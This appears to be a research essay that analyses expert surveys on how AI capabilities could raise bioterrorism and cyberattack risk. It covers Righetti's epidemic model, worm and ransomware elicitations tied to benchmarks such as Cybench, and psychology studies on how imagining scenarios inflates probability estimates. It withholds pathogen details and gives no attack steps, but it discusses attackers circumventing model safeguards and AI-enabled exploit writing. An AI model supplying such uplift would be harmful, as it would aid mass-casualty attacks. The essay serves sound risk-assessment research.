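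| Term | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

At the baseline, multiplying down the columns gives about 0.0060 attacks a year from the PhDs, 0.0016 from the graduates and 0.0005 from everyone else. The total is 0.0081, or roughly one attack every 120 years. Righetti sets E at 20%, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.0081 × 0.2, or about 0.16%. The same steps with the changed values give 0.057 attacks a year and an epidemic probability of about 1.1%. His simulations, which draw each term from a range of values, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

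PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. Under the scenario, the graduates account for 60% of the risk because there are so many of them.

The condition itself, however, says only that graduates succeed more often. If L for the graduates rises from 1% to 11% and every other term keeps its baseline value, the epidemic probability is

(0.0060 + 0.0172 + 0.0005) × 0.2 ≈ 0.47%.

Only a third of the increase comes from the trial result. The rest comes from Righetti's inferences that an AI able to coach graduates would also help PhDs and everyone else, and that more people would attempt an attack if they expected to succeed. Both inferences are reasonable, but a colleague could accept the condition, reject them and arrive at less than half his estimate.

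The second threshold has no separate effect on the numbers. AI that helps with planning should raise O, but Righetti left it unchanged. Graduates who can make a virus without AI are probably unusually capable and would also cope well with practical obstacles. Once AI has helped many ordinary graduates through the laboratory stage too, the average person who gets that far is less capable. He assumes that this drop in average ability roughly cancels the benefit of the help with planning.

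The same table gives a rough idea of the epidemic risk if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. If L is 50% for the graduates and nothing else changes, the epidemic probability is about 1.7%, not far from the 1.25% in the 2025 survey. The comparison is loose because the survey's death threshold was ten times higher and its attackers were not limited to small groups. If L is also 50% for everyone else, the probability is nearly 7%, so the answer depends heavily on whom an expert pictures when she reads "non-experts".

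Adding Virus Discovery raises Righetti's annual probability only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes each epidemic would be deadlier. A survey that asked only for the probability of an epidemic above a fixed size would miss most of that difference.

### The reviewers and the two sets of figures

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts whose published work expressed different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its own survey, without Righetti knowing their views. He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

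Each reviewer gave a low and a high estimate for every term, saw what the model made of them, and could then give a different overall answer. They could revise their answers in a second round, as in the Delphi method. The published figures are medians across all of them:

| Estimate | Baseline | AI crosses both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

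Both rows of the table refer to the same scenario, before any added safeguards, and the ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. The web summary of Righetti's report presents the increase from 0.1% to 0.6% as his own estimate, but in the full report those figures are the reviewers' medians. The web summary also gives figures of about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damages, which match neither row of estimates in the full report. It may describe an earlier draft.

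The reviewers' agreement with Righetti supports his estimates less strongly than agreement from a fresh survey would. The reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards his. The five superforecasters had also taken part in the survey whose results he used to build the model. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between giving people more information and anchoring them to it. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same term did not overlap.

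### What a biological vignette has to leave out

In biology, a description precise enough to remove all ambiguity could itself be an *information hazard*, meaning true information that could help an attacker cause harm if it spreads. Righetti declines to discuss which viruses could start an epidemic and offers some further details only to decision-makers who ask. His 20% figure for E relies heavily on private conversations with experts, so ordinary readers cannot check the evidence behind it.

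Secrecy also means that experts on the same panel may know different things. In the 2025 survey, the median expert thought that, without mandatory screening, 10% of graduates could overcome one practical obstacle to an attack. A large cluster gave much higher figures, and some cited private tests. A panel's organisers cannot circulate such tests as freely as ordinary background reading, so the usual exchange of reasons is less likely to settle the disagreement.

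Respondents to the same survey also disagreed about whether any known virus could cause a new epidemic if released, with one cluster of high answers and one of low. Some people who answered above 95% pointed to COVID-19, although a past pandemic strain would not necessarily cause another pandemic today. An example in the question might have prevented this misunderstanding, but it would have had to name a dangerous virus. Other respondents were unsure whether to account for public health measures, which they were meant to do. One more sentence could have clarified this without revealing sensitive information.

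Researchers can keep sensitive details out of a vignette by describing an outcome instead of the method that produces it. In Righetti's Virus Discovery threshold, respondents learn that a panel of judges considers a design dangerous, but they never see the design. A virologist therefore can't apply her own knowledge to it and has to decide how far to trust judges she has never met. An AI specialist who forecasts the condition has to predict how a government panel would vote.

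A test score avoids the hazard almost completely, which may be one reason researchers favour it. A harmless laboratory task is a compromise, because what the participants did can be shared safely, but the domain expert has to judge how closely the task resembles making a weapon. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, most respondents thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus.

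### Skill that a written test does not measure

Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A new student may need months of supervised work to carry out a procedure reliably, even with good written instructions. The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how much the need for such knowledge protects against attackers. Some thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to make a known virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

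How an expert reacts to a test score should largely depend on whether she thinks novices are held back mainly by missing information or by lack of practice. An AI that answers difficult troubleshooting questions removes much of the barrier if novices mainly lack information. If they mainly lack practice, the same AI may be excellent at explaining a mistake that the novice cannot correct by hand or has not noticed. The score is the same either way, so an expert given a vignette with only the score will base her answer mostly on her prior opinion.

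*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews a RAND Corporation study in which 45 people, some with expertise in biology or language models, worked in groups to plan a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned each group either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans from groups with a model did not score significantly higher. In an earlier study by Soice and colleagues, three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots for a similar exercise. That study had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift.

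Righetti's Ops Coach threshold uses RAND's scoring scale, on which teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 out of 9. A rise to 7 would mean much better plans on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* stresses that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to an attack, and someone still has to carry out a written plan. This is why Righetti pairs the planning condition with a laboratory trial.

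Laboratory trials give experts more direct evidence of novices' skill, but respondents do not treat that skill as the whole risk. After learning that AI had given novices no detectable advantage in the first trial, respondents in Parry and colleagues' study lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. The median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

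### A baseline without past events

Cybersecurity specialists can compare their estimates with decades of recorded incidents, but biosecurity experts have almost no precedents to use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the rate of attempted, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times as effectively zero. Biosecurity experts are therefore uncertain about the baseline risk even before they consider a new AI capability.

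Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs does little to settle disagreements about its risk, and two experts could differ fivefold for their whole careers without either being clearly wrong. Suppose one puts the annual risk at 0.3% and the other at 1.5%. If each year is independent, the first estimate implies a 97% chance (0.997^10) of ten years without an epidemic, and the second implies an 86% chance (0.985^10). Ten quiet years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13.

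Righetti estimated the rate of attempts from comparable events. From known cases of people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, he derived a rate of about 0.01 attempts a year per million science and engineering graduates. From listed plots to assassinate US presidents, he derived about 0.1 per million people. He settled on 0.03 for graduates. The survey's answers ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million. The highest rate would mean that 2,000 of his 20 million graduates set out to cause an epidemic every year, and Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question.

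Medians hide much of this disagreement. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median baseline was 0.3%, the lower quartile 0.005% and the upper quartile 1%. A respondent at the lower quartile who expected a vignette's AI to multiply the risk by five would still estimate only 0.025%, far below the median baseline. The range narrowed considerably in the follow-up survey, after respondents had seen the trial result and one another's forecasts. This may reflect both better information and a reluctance to stand apart from the group.

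Which group appears more worried also depends on the size of the harm. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* discusses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting exercise with superforecasters and specialists. The median biorisk expert put the probability of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 1%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.01%. The experts expected more uses of biological weapons that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. The similarity between experts' and superforecasters' answers in the 2025 survey may therefore not extend to smaller attacks or to extinction.

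Surveys without capability vignettes can give much higher figures. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that 272 researchers gave a 12% probability that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would cause a catastrophe (more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2030 with efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% without them. Spread evenly over five years, 12% is about 2.5% a year, roughly eight times the baseline in the 2025 biosecurity survey.

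The 12% covers weapons of every kind and counts financial damage as well as deaths, so the two figures measure different harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appears to be the paper behind the Axios report, gives 18 of the 24 risks it covers at least a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years if present trends continue. The 12% isn't tied to a stated AI capability, so a biologist who thinks it is too high can't tell from the figure whether she disagrees with the researchers about AI or about weapons.

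## Vignettes in cybersecurity elicitations

Past incidents are a poor guide for cybersecurity specialists estimating future losses. For their worm survey, Halstead and Righetti used a dataset of 17 major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023. Some of its sources estimate, without explaining how, that a single worm in the early 2000s caused more than $60 billion in losses. Halstead and Righetti consider such estimates far too high. The threat has also changed. Lone hackers launched many of the attacks before 2005, but better security then made worms too difficult for them. The only attacks in the dataset since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which states released in 2017.

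An estimate of the risk from AI therefore depends partly on what would happen if lone hackers regained an ability they have lost. Researchers have described AI's capabilities to specialists in two ways. Halstead and Righetti asked specialists to imagine the result of an uplift study. SaferAI, the research organisation that developed the risk-modelling method described earlier, showed specialists test tasks and asked them to assume that an AI model could solve those tasks.

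### An imagined study of hackers

Halstead and Righetti built their condition around what they concluded is the hardest step in making a destructive worm, getting an *elite exploit*. This is attack code that works against very widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within about two months North Korea and Russia had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. The dataset has no other major worm after 2009, which suggests that attackers had been missing these exploits.

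In the condition, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write such exploits within three months with AI. These hackers are individual professionals who would otherwise spend a few weeks and at most $10,000 on an attack. Respondents thought that between 10,000 and 100,000 such people exist, so the vignette describes between 2,500 and 25,000 people who can write exploits that only the most capable states could reliably produce at the time. By default, respondents also had to assume that the AI models had open weights and no safeguards.

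Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. A second wave in December 2025 and January 2026 had 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had already commented on drafts of the report.

Unlike the reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model, the respondents received a 16-page summary of the evidence without any of Halstead and Righetti's estimates, and they could not discuss their answers. Halstead and Righetti now think sharing everything would have been better, because they found it hard to tell why respondents disagreed with them.

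### Who is willing and who is able

In the second wave, respondents estimated the terms of the risk model over a full year, compared with three months in the first. The table gives median estimates for the baseline, in which AI improves no further. Each cell lists the figures for the authors, experts and superforecasters, in that order. The last column is the product of two of the survey's medians, the chance of being able to write an elite exploit and the chance of being able to do the rest of the work on a worm.

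| Attackers | At least one would be willing | Able to make a worm |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% / 90% / 99% | about 0% for all |
| Individual professionals | 85% / 85% / 99% | about 0% for all |
| Teams of 10 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 2% / 0.05% / 12.5% |
| State teams of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 15% / 67% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 92% / 94% |

All three groups thought that the people most willing to release a worm were unable to make one. They disagreed about whether criminal groups and states would want to release one. Halstead and Righetti point out that a worm can spread back to the attacker's own country, as NotPetya did to Russia, and that a rare exploit is usually more useful to a state for espionage. They have little confidence in their low figures because there are only one or two historical cases.

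Applying the formula for an attack from any class to these medians gives an annual probability of about 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. These results are rough because a product of medians need not match any one person's view, and the expert figures come from only four people. If the experts had shared the authors' views on willingness, their probability would have been about 3%. Halstead and Righetti report that the groups broadly agree on the order of magnitude of the risk, but these baseline figures agree only loosely. Nearly all of the gap comes from the estimates of willingness, which depend on attackers' motives, and knowing how to write an exploit may not help anyone judge those.

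### What the condition leaves to be inferred

In the vignette, a quarter of professional hackers can write the exploit, but they can't necessarily complete the worm. Halstead and Righetti put such hackers' chance of managing the remaining tasks over a year at 8%, the superforecasters at 7% and the experts at 0%. After the 2017 leak, anyone could download the exploits, but it was states, not lone hackers, that launched the destructive worms. The hackers may just have been too slow, since most computers received a patch within a few months.

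Halstead and Righetti think that an AI able to write elite exploits would probably help with the other tasks too, since both depend on general programming skill. The authors' medians show how much rests on this inference. If AI helps only with the exploit, the chance of a worm from this class is

0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7%,

and the total rises from about 4% to 6%. If AI also removes the other obstacles, the chance from this class is 0.25 × 0.85 = 21%, and the total rises to 25%. At $10 billion an attack, the uplift is about $0.2 billion a year in one case and $2 billion in the other. Respondents who accepted every word of the condition could still have been this far apart.

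The same capability would also look less dramatic against the experts' higher baseline. Adding a 21% chance of attack from lone hackers multiplies the authors' 4% by about six, but raises the experts' 38% by only a third, to 51%. The expected uplift in dollars is similar, about $2.0 billion with the authors' baseline and $1.3 billion with the experts'. An estimate of how many times AI multiplies the risk is therefore sensitive to disagreements about states, which are unrelated to the vignette.

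The model also has difficulty with conditions about a share of people. For simplicity, Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone in a class has the same ability, so a 2% capability means a 2% chance that the whole class can make a worm and a 98% chance that nobody in it can. Suppose instead that 2% of hackers can make a worm, and that 100 hackers (an invented number) would release one if they could. If ability and willingness are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 is able is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The model would give about 2%. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

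### The modelled and the direct estimates

Respondents in the first wave also estimated the overall risk directly. Under the vignette, the estimated probability of a $10 billion worm tripled, and median expected damages from all destructive worms in 2026 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The increase estimated with the risk model was smaller, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with very wide ranges.

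The direct estimates imply a larger increase than that. For example, if expected damages rose two- to fivefold to reach $20 billion, between $10 billion and $16 billion would be new. Some of the difference comes from what each method counts. The model covers only the first major attack of the year, because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators, and either would change the risk of the next one. It also uses the authors' own figure for damage. But it assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, which should have raised its result.

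The direct estimates also look high compared with past losses. Expected damages of $20 billion after a fivefold rise imply a baseline of $4 billion a year. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or less than $1 billion a year averaged over 2009 to 2023. Respondents may have been allowing for a worse attack than either. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the most damaging versions of those worms could have cost around $100 billion, and a 4% annual chance of such an attack would explain the $4 billion baseline.

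### Test tasks as capability levels

SaferAI published its pilot in March 2025 as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues). The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles from competitions for human teams. Each puzzle has a known *first solve time*, the time the fastest team needed. The researchers picked five puzzles relevant to attackers, with first solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes, and used them as five levels of AI capability.

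The harm was much narrower than in the worm survey. In the scenario, a criminal group has already used phishing emails to break into a large American company. The experts estimated the probability that the group would then develop and deploy malware, assuming that a given puzzle was the hardest the AI model could solve. They learned beforehand that professional forecasters had put the probability without AI at 25%.

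Eleven of the twenty people invited accepted, and seven answered every question. SaferAI then excluded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle: half for reading and making a private estimate, five minutes for discussion, and the rest for a revised estimate.

The experts gave higher estimates for models that could solve harder puzzles. They thought the AI models of the time raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The table shows the final answers of the five experts whose estimates the paper lists for each of the first four puzzles.

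| First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |

Discussion brought people within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. For the 244-minute puzzle, the average private estimates were about 52% in Group A and 34% in Group B. After five minutes of discussion, they were 58% and 33%. Murray and colleagues had split people from the same organisation across the groups, so the gap probably does not reflect a difference between institutions. With so few people, one persuasive speaker could have produced it.

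### What a solved puzzle says about an attack

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that a competition puzzle is a single, self-contained problem, whereas real malicious software has to cope with many connected ones. A puzzle's designer also makes sure it can be solved, while an attacker on a live network doesn't know whether a weakness exists, and someone may be watching for mistakes. Group B added that few people know how to use a language model well. This fits a later finding by Zhang and colleagues that biology novices using AI models scored lower than the models did alone.

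The two groups disagreed about what the test measures, and more information about the AI model would not have resolved that. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of the same kind will not help. They recommend tests closer to the real harm, particularly uplift studies.

One member of Group A gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute puzzle (40%) than for the 42-minute one (45%), explaining that the longer puzzle was more tedious and demanded less creativity. But a model whose hardest solvable puzzle takes people 123 minutes should also be able to solve the 42-minute one, so the estimate should not have fallen. The expert had apparently judged how useful the skill needed for each puzzle would be, while the puzzles were meant to indicate general ability. Other participants felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in ascending order of difficulty,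 so this ordering may explain part of the steady rise in estimates.

The experts also asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the puzzle every time or only once in several attempts, none of which a benchmark score shows.

With the worm condition, respondents don't have to translate a test result into practical ability, because the imagined hackers have made real exploits. They have to judge the later stages instead, such as who would attack and how much the rest of the work would slow the attackers down. But the condition is hard to check, because a study to confirm it would take three months of each hacker's time and leave the successful ones with dangerous attack code. By contrast, a developer can run Cybench on a new model soon after training it and look up the matching estimate.

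### The ransomware survey

SaferAI extended the approach in December 2025 with *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), which presents nine risk models covering attackers from hobbyists to the most capable states. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing several steps, which come from a standard public catalogue of attackers' objectives.

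Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine risk models, in which criminals attack small businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). For the other eight, SaferAI prompted language models to answer as experts.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists for the ransomware model, and nine took part. They worked with Cybench and with BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each term and level of difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first worked alone, then revised their answers after an online discussion led by superforecasters. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence rather than reach a consensus.

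The researchers report two main capability levels. "State of the art" meant the best scores at the time, 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. "Saturated" meant AI could reliably do every task on both benchmarks. At both levels, the attackers had unrestricted access to the model.

The human experts thought that total risk increased with each step up in task difficulty. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This is partly because probabilities have a ceiling. A probability that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, while one expert could expect twice as many attackers and another fifty times as many. A few very high answers pulled the average estimate of total risk above three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

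Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same figure for every level of difficulty. With ten terms and five levels, each expert had to make about 50 judgements, and the process took weeks or months. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from any of the nine models.

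### Narrow questions and accumulated error

SaferAI asks many small questions so that each concerns something a specialist knows about. A person who has spent years investigating break-ins can say how often attackers fail at a particular stage, but has no special knowledge of the total cost of AI-enabled crime. The answers also show where AI would make the most difference. If attackers usually fail at one stage and AI would help them through it, defenders know what to strengthen and benchmark designers know what to test. As in the worm survey, the answers also show which terms the experts disagree about.

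However, small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied together. SaferAI's pilot scenario has six components. If AI increases each by a factor of 1.2, equivalent to a rise from 25% to 30%, expected losses increase by a factor of 1.2^6, or about 3. If it increases each by a factor of 1.4, equivalent to a rise from 25% to 35%, they increase by a factor of 1.4^6, or about 7.5. The experts in the pilot could not settle between 30% and 35% for a single step, and the same difference in every component would change the estimated increase in losses by a factor of 2.5.

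Independent errors would partly cancel, as overestimates at some steps offset underestimates at others, but errors with a common source do not. Someone who shares Group A's view of competition puzzles will give a high answer at every step, so one questionable belief produces a very large total when the answers are multiplied. Murray and colleagues let this effect show in their results by drawing all the terms in each simulation from the same expert, so that a consistently pessimistic expert produces a pessimistic result.

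Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also make the estimate for the whole attack too low. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time while the other half succeed 50% of the time. The average success rate at each step, taken by itself, is 70%, and multiplying five of those averages gives 17%. But the true rate of success across all five steps is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.5^5, which is 31%, because the attackers who get past the early steps are mostly the skilled ones. SaferAI therefore asks for the probability of each step given success at the one before. An expert who forgets that condition will underestimate the attack's chance of success, even if each answer is an accurate average for its step.

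Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question into parts sometimes improves accuracy, but also that simple forecasting models generally do at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Each extra term is another choice for the researcher to make and for critics to check. Halstead and Righetti's own model has only three terms for each class of attacker, and they used direct estimates to check its structure. Combining a simple model with this check seems better while panels are so small. A direct estimate can hide just as many errors, but a large gap between it and the model's result at least shows that something needs explaining.

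### Defenders, attackers and dates

Defenders can use the same AI to fix software flaws, but neither research group included this in its estimates of the added risk. SaferAI left it out because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Leaving defence out tends to overstate the risk, at least in the longer run. In the short run attackers may have the advantage, because customers can take months to install a fix even when the company writes it quickly.

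Halstead and Righetti asked about defence separately. In one version of the vignette, vetted defenders had the unrestricted model for four months before the public release of its weights. In another, the weights stayed closed and the company applied safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk compared with open release, but individuals disagreed widely on how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough. Others expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers, which would help somewhat because they are the people who gain a new ability in the vignette.

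An estimate that assumes unrestricted access has to account for the chance of getting around safeguards before it can be applied to a model that has them. Suppose an expert gives a criminal group a 60% chance of success with the model and a 25% chance without it, and the group has a 50% chance of getting around the safeguards. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25%, or 42.5%.

The history of worms shows how far defences can shift. Microsoft began issuing regular security updates in 2003 in response to worm attacks. In 2004 it changed the default settings of Windows XP, and the share of users with current software rose from 5% to 90%. An expert in 2002 who assumed that only hackers' skills would change would have predicted more worms. Attackers adjust too. Criminals who want money have mostly preferred targeted extortion, since a worm that spreads everywhere draws police attention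 in many countries. Attackers may also use a method that the vignette does not mention. Reviewers of the worm report suggested several ways to cause similar damage without an elite exploit, and AI might make one of them possible before the vignette's condition is met.

SaferAI warns that cybercrime data more than a year old may no longer describe the present. Benchmark results go out of date at least as quickly. Leading models solved about 20% of Cybench tasks in early 2025 and 55% by October. An estimate tied to a specific benchmark task stays usable for longer than one tied to "state of the art" AI, provided that criminals and defenders have not changed much.

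When respondents considered the worm condition, AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. That changed in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model. Halstead and Righetti still do not think the condition has been met, because Anthropic had not released a version without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an unprotected, open-weight version would meet it. The ability may therefore already exist, with only limited access to it keeping the condition from being met. The respondents' estimates were for 2026, so a developer deciding about a release in 2027 would need to ask again.

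## How imagining a scenario changes its judged probability

People who have imagined or explained an event tend to judge it more probable afterwards, even if they know a researcher made it up. This *imagination effect* may raise the estimates experts give in response to capability vignettes, because they first have to picture an AI that may not exist yet, and often an attack as well.

### Explaining or imagining one outcome

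Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still judged it more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe this study as the first demonstration of the effect.

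Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people don't explain how it would come about. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record. In both experiments, some participants also explained the event they had imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of participants who only imagined it.

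Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that participants who imagined being arrested for a crime or winning a prize later thought such events were more likely to happen to them.

To measure the effect, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 volunteers early in the 1993 baseball season who considered themselves knowledgeable about the sport, and gave them information on the seven teams in one division. Some explained how the Montreal Expos might win the division, and some of those then explained how a second team might win it. Everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win.

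| What participants explained | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Marlins, a new and weak team | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised its judged probability by 23 percentage points. Participants who had explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, but even that looks high. On average, they ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have remained for the other five teams, four of which they ranked not far behind.

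### Naming the harm beside the condition

Asking about a single outcome may lead people to overestimate its probability, even without a story about how it happens. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) tested this with questions about the probability of an outcome given a condition, the same form as a vignette question. They showed 30 undergraduates 45 pairs of words. For each pair, the students estimated what percentage of people shown the first word would reply with the second when asked for the first word that came to mind. The average estimate was 49.6%, while the true average, taken from earlier surveys of people's actual replies, was 9.4%. In another experiment, students' estimates for the two most common replies to the same word added up to 143%.

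Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the outcome draws attention to the parts of the condition that fit it. Students overestimated most when the second word strongly suggested the first, but the first rarely brought the second to mind. They expected about 64% of people to reply to the first word with the second, and 2% did. Their estimates for unrelated words were close to zero, so people do not inflate every estimate.

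A biologist who reads about novices with AI next to the words "more than 100,000 deaths" may likewise notice every way the first could lead to the second. Some of those connections are real, and finding them is her task. But the baseline question describes no new capability for her to connect to the deaths. If the inflation seen with word pairs also occurs with epidemics, it could raise her estimate under the vignette more than her baseline estimate, and make AI seem to multiply the risk by more than she would otherwise think.

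### Imagining the same event repeatedly

Elicitations often ask experts to consider the same scenario several times, as SaferAI's ransomware survey did. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied repetition with 30 students, who listed people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random, and the students imagined 90 events in the next five years, each involving one person, one place and one object. They were asked to make a third of the events positive, a third negative and a third neutral. The next day they imagined half of the events three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5.

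Imagining events repeatedly raised their average plausibility rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for negative events and from 2.47 to 2.81 for positive ones. The rise for neutral events, from 2.66 to 2.79, was small enough to be chance. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found a similar rise across all events, from 2.60 to 2.93.

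Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because they feared that students would rate the probability of such odd, specific events near zero whatever they had imagined. This limits what we can infer from the result about risk estimates. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* uses "plausibility" for how readily people can imagine a future and treat it as a basis for action, and distinguishes this from how probable that future is. A specialist could come to find an attack easier to take seriously and still put its probability at 1%.

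The newest experiment on imagining the future found that it did not raise judged probability. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, had 187 students list personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve them. One group then imagined achieving each goal three times, for 15 seconds each time, while a comparison group searched for rotated letters on a screen. Immediately afterwards, the students who had imagined success did not rate it as more likely. Ten minutes later they rated it as less likely than the comparison group did, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Anderson and colleagues suggest that many students had pictured these goals before the experiment, and that imagining a success can partly take the place of achieving it. The first suggestion may also apply to biosecurity specialists,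 because imagining one more engineered epidemic may do little to change the estimate of someone who has thought about them for ten years.

### Two accounts of the effect

Carroll explained his results by the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind. A student who has just pictured Carter's victory can bring it to mind more easily than Ford's. Wording can have the same effect. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when the wording made it easy to imagine other people who would also match, even though some of the differences in wording should not have mattered.

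Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed another account. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and consider how well it would account for the evidence. While doing so, they look for different information and interpret ambiguous facts in its favour. Afterwards, they don't fully return to their original view. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it.

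Hirt and Markman's second experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the first account, in which people judge by the facts they remember. Students read about a coming game between two invented football teams. Some explained both a close win and an easy win by the same team. They remembered more facts in that team's favour, but their predictions favoured it no more than those of students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman conclude that people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it, and that a second explanation prompts them to try other stories. Szpunar and Schacter found that students whose plausibility ratings rose most also reported the largest gains in ease, detail and emotional arousal. Arousal correlated most strongly with the rise in plausibility, but a correlation among 30 people can't show which of these caused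 it.

If the effect depends on how easily a scenario can be imagined, a dry, technical description of a capability should do little to make experts think it more likely to arrive. If Koehler is right, the instruction to assume the capability raises its judged probability however dry the wording, and an expert who has spent an hour assuming it will afterwards think it more likely to arrive.

### Concreteness, vividness and causal explanation

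Critics who call a vignette too vivid may be objecting to any of three features, each of which can appear without the others. *Concreteness* is the use of precise terms, such as "at least 20% of science graduates within six months". *Vividness* is emotional or sensory detail, such as the smell of the laboratory or the fear of the first patients. A *causal explanation* describes how the capability would lead to the harm.

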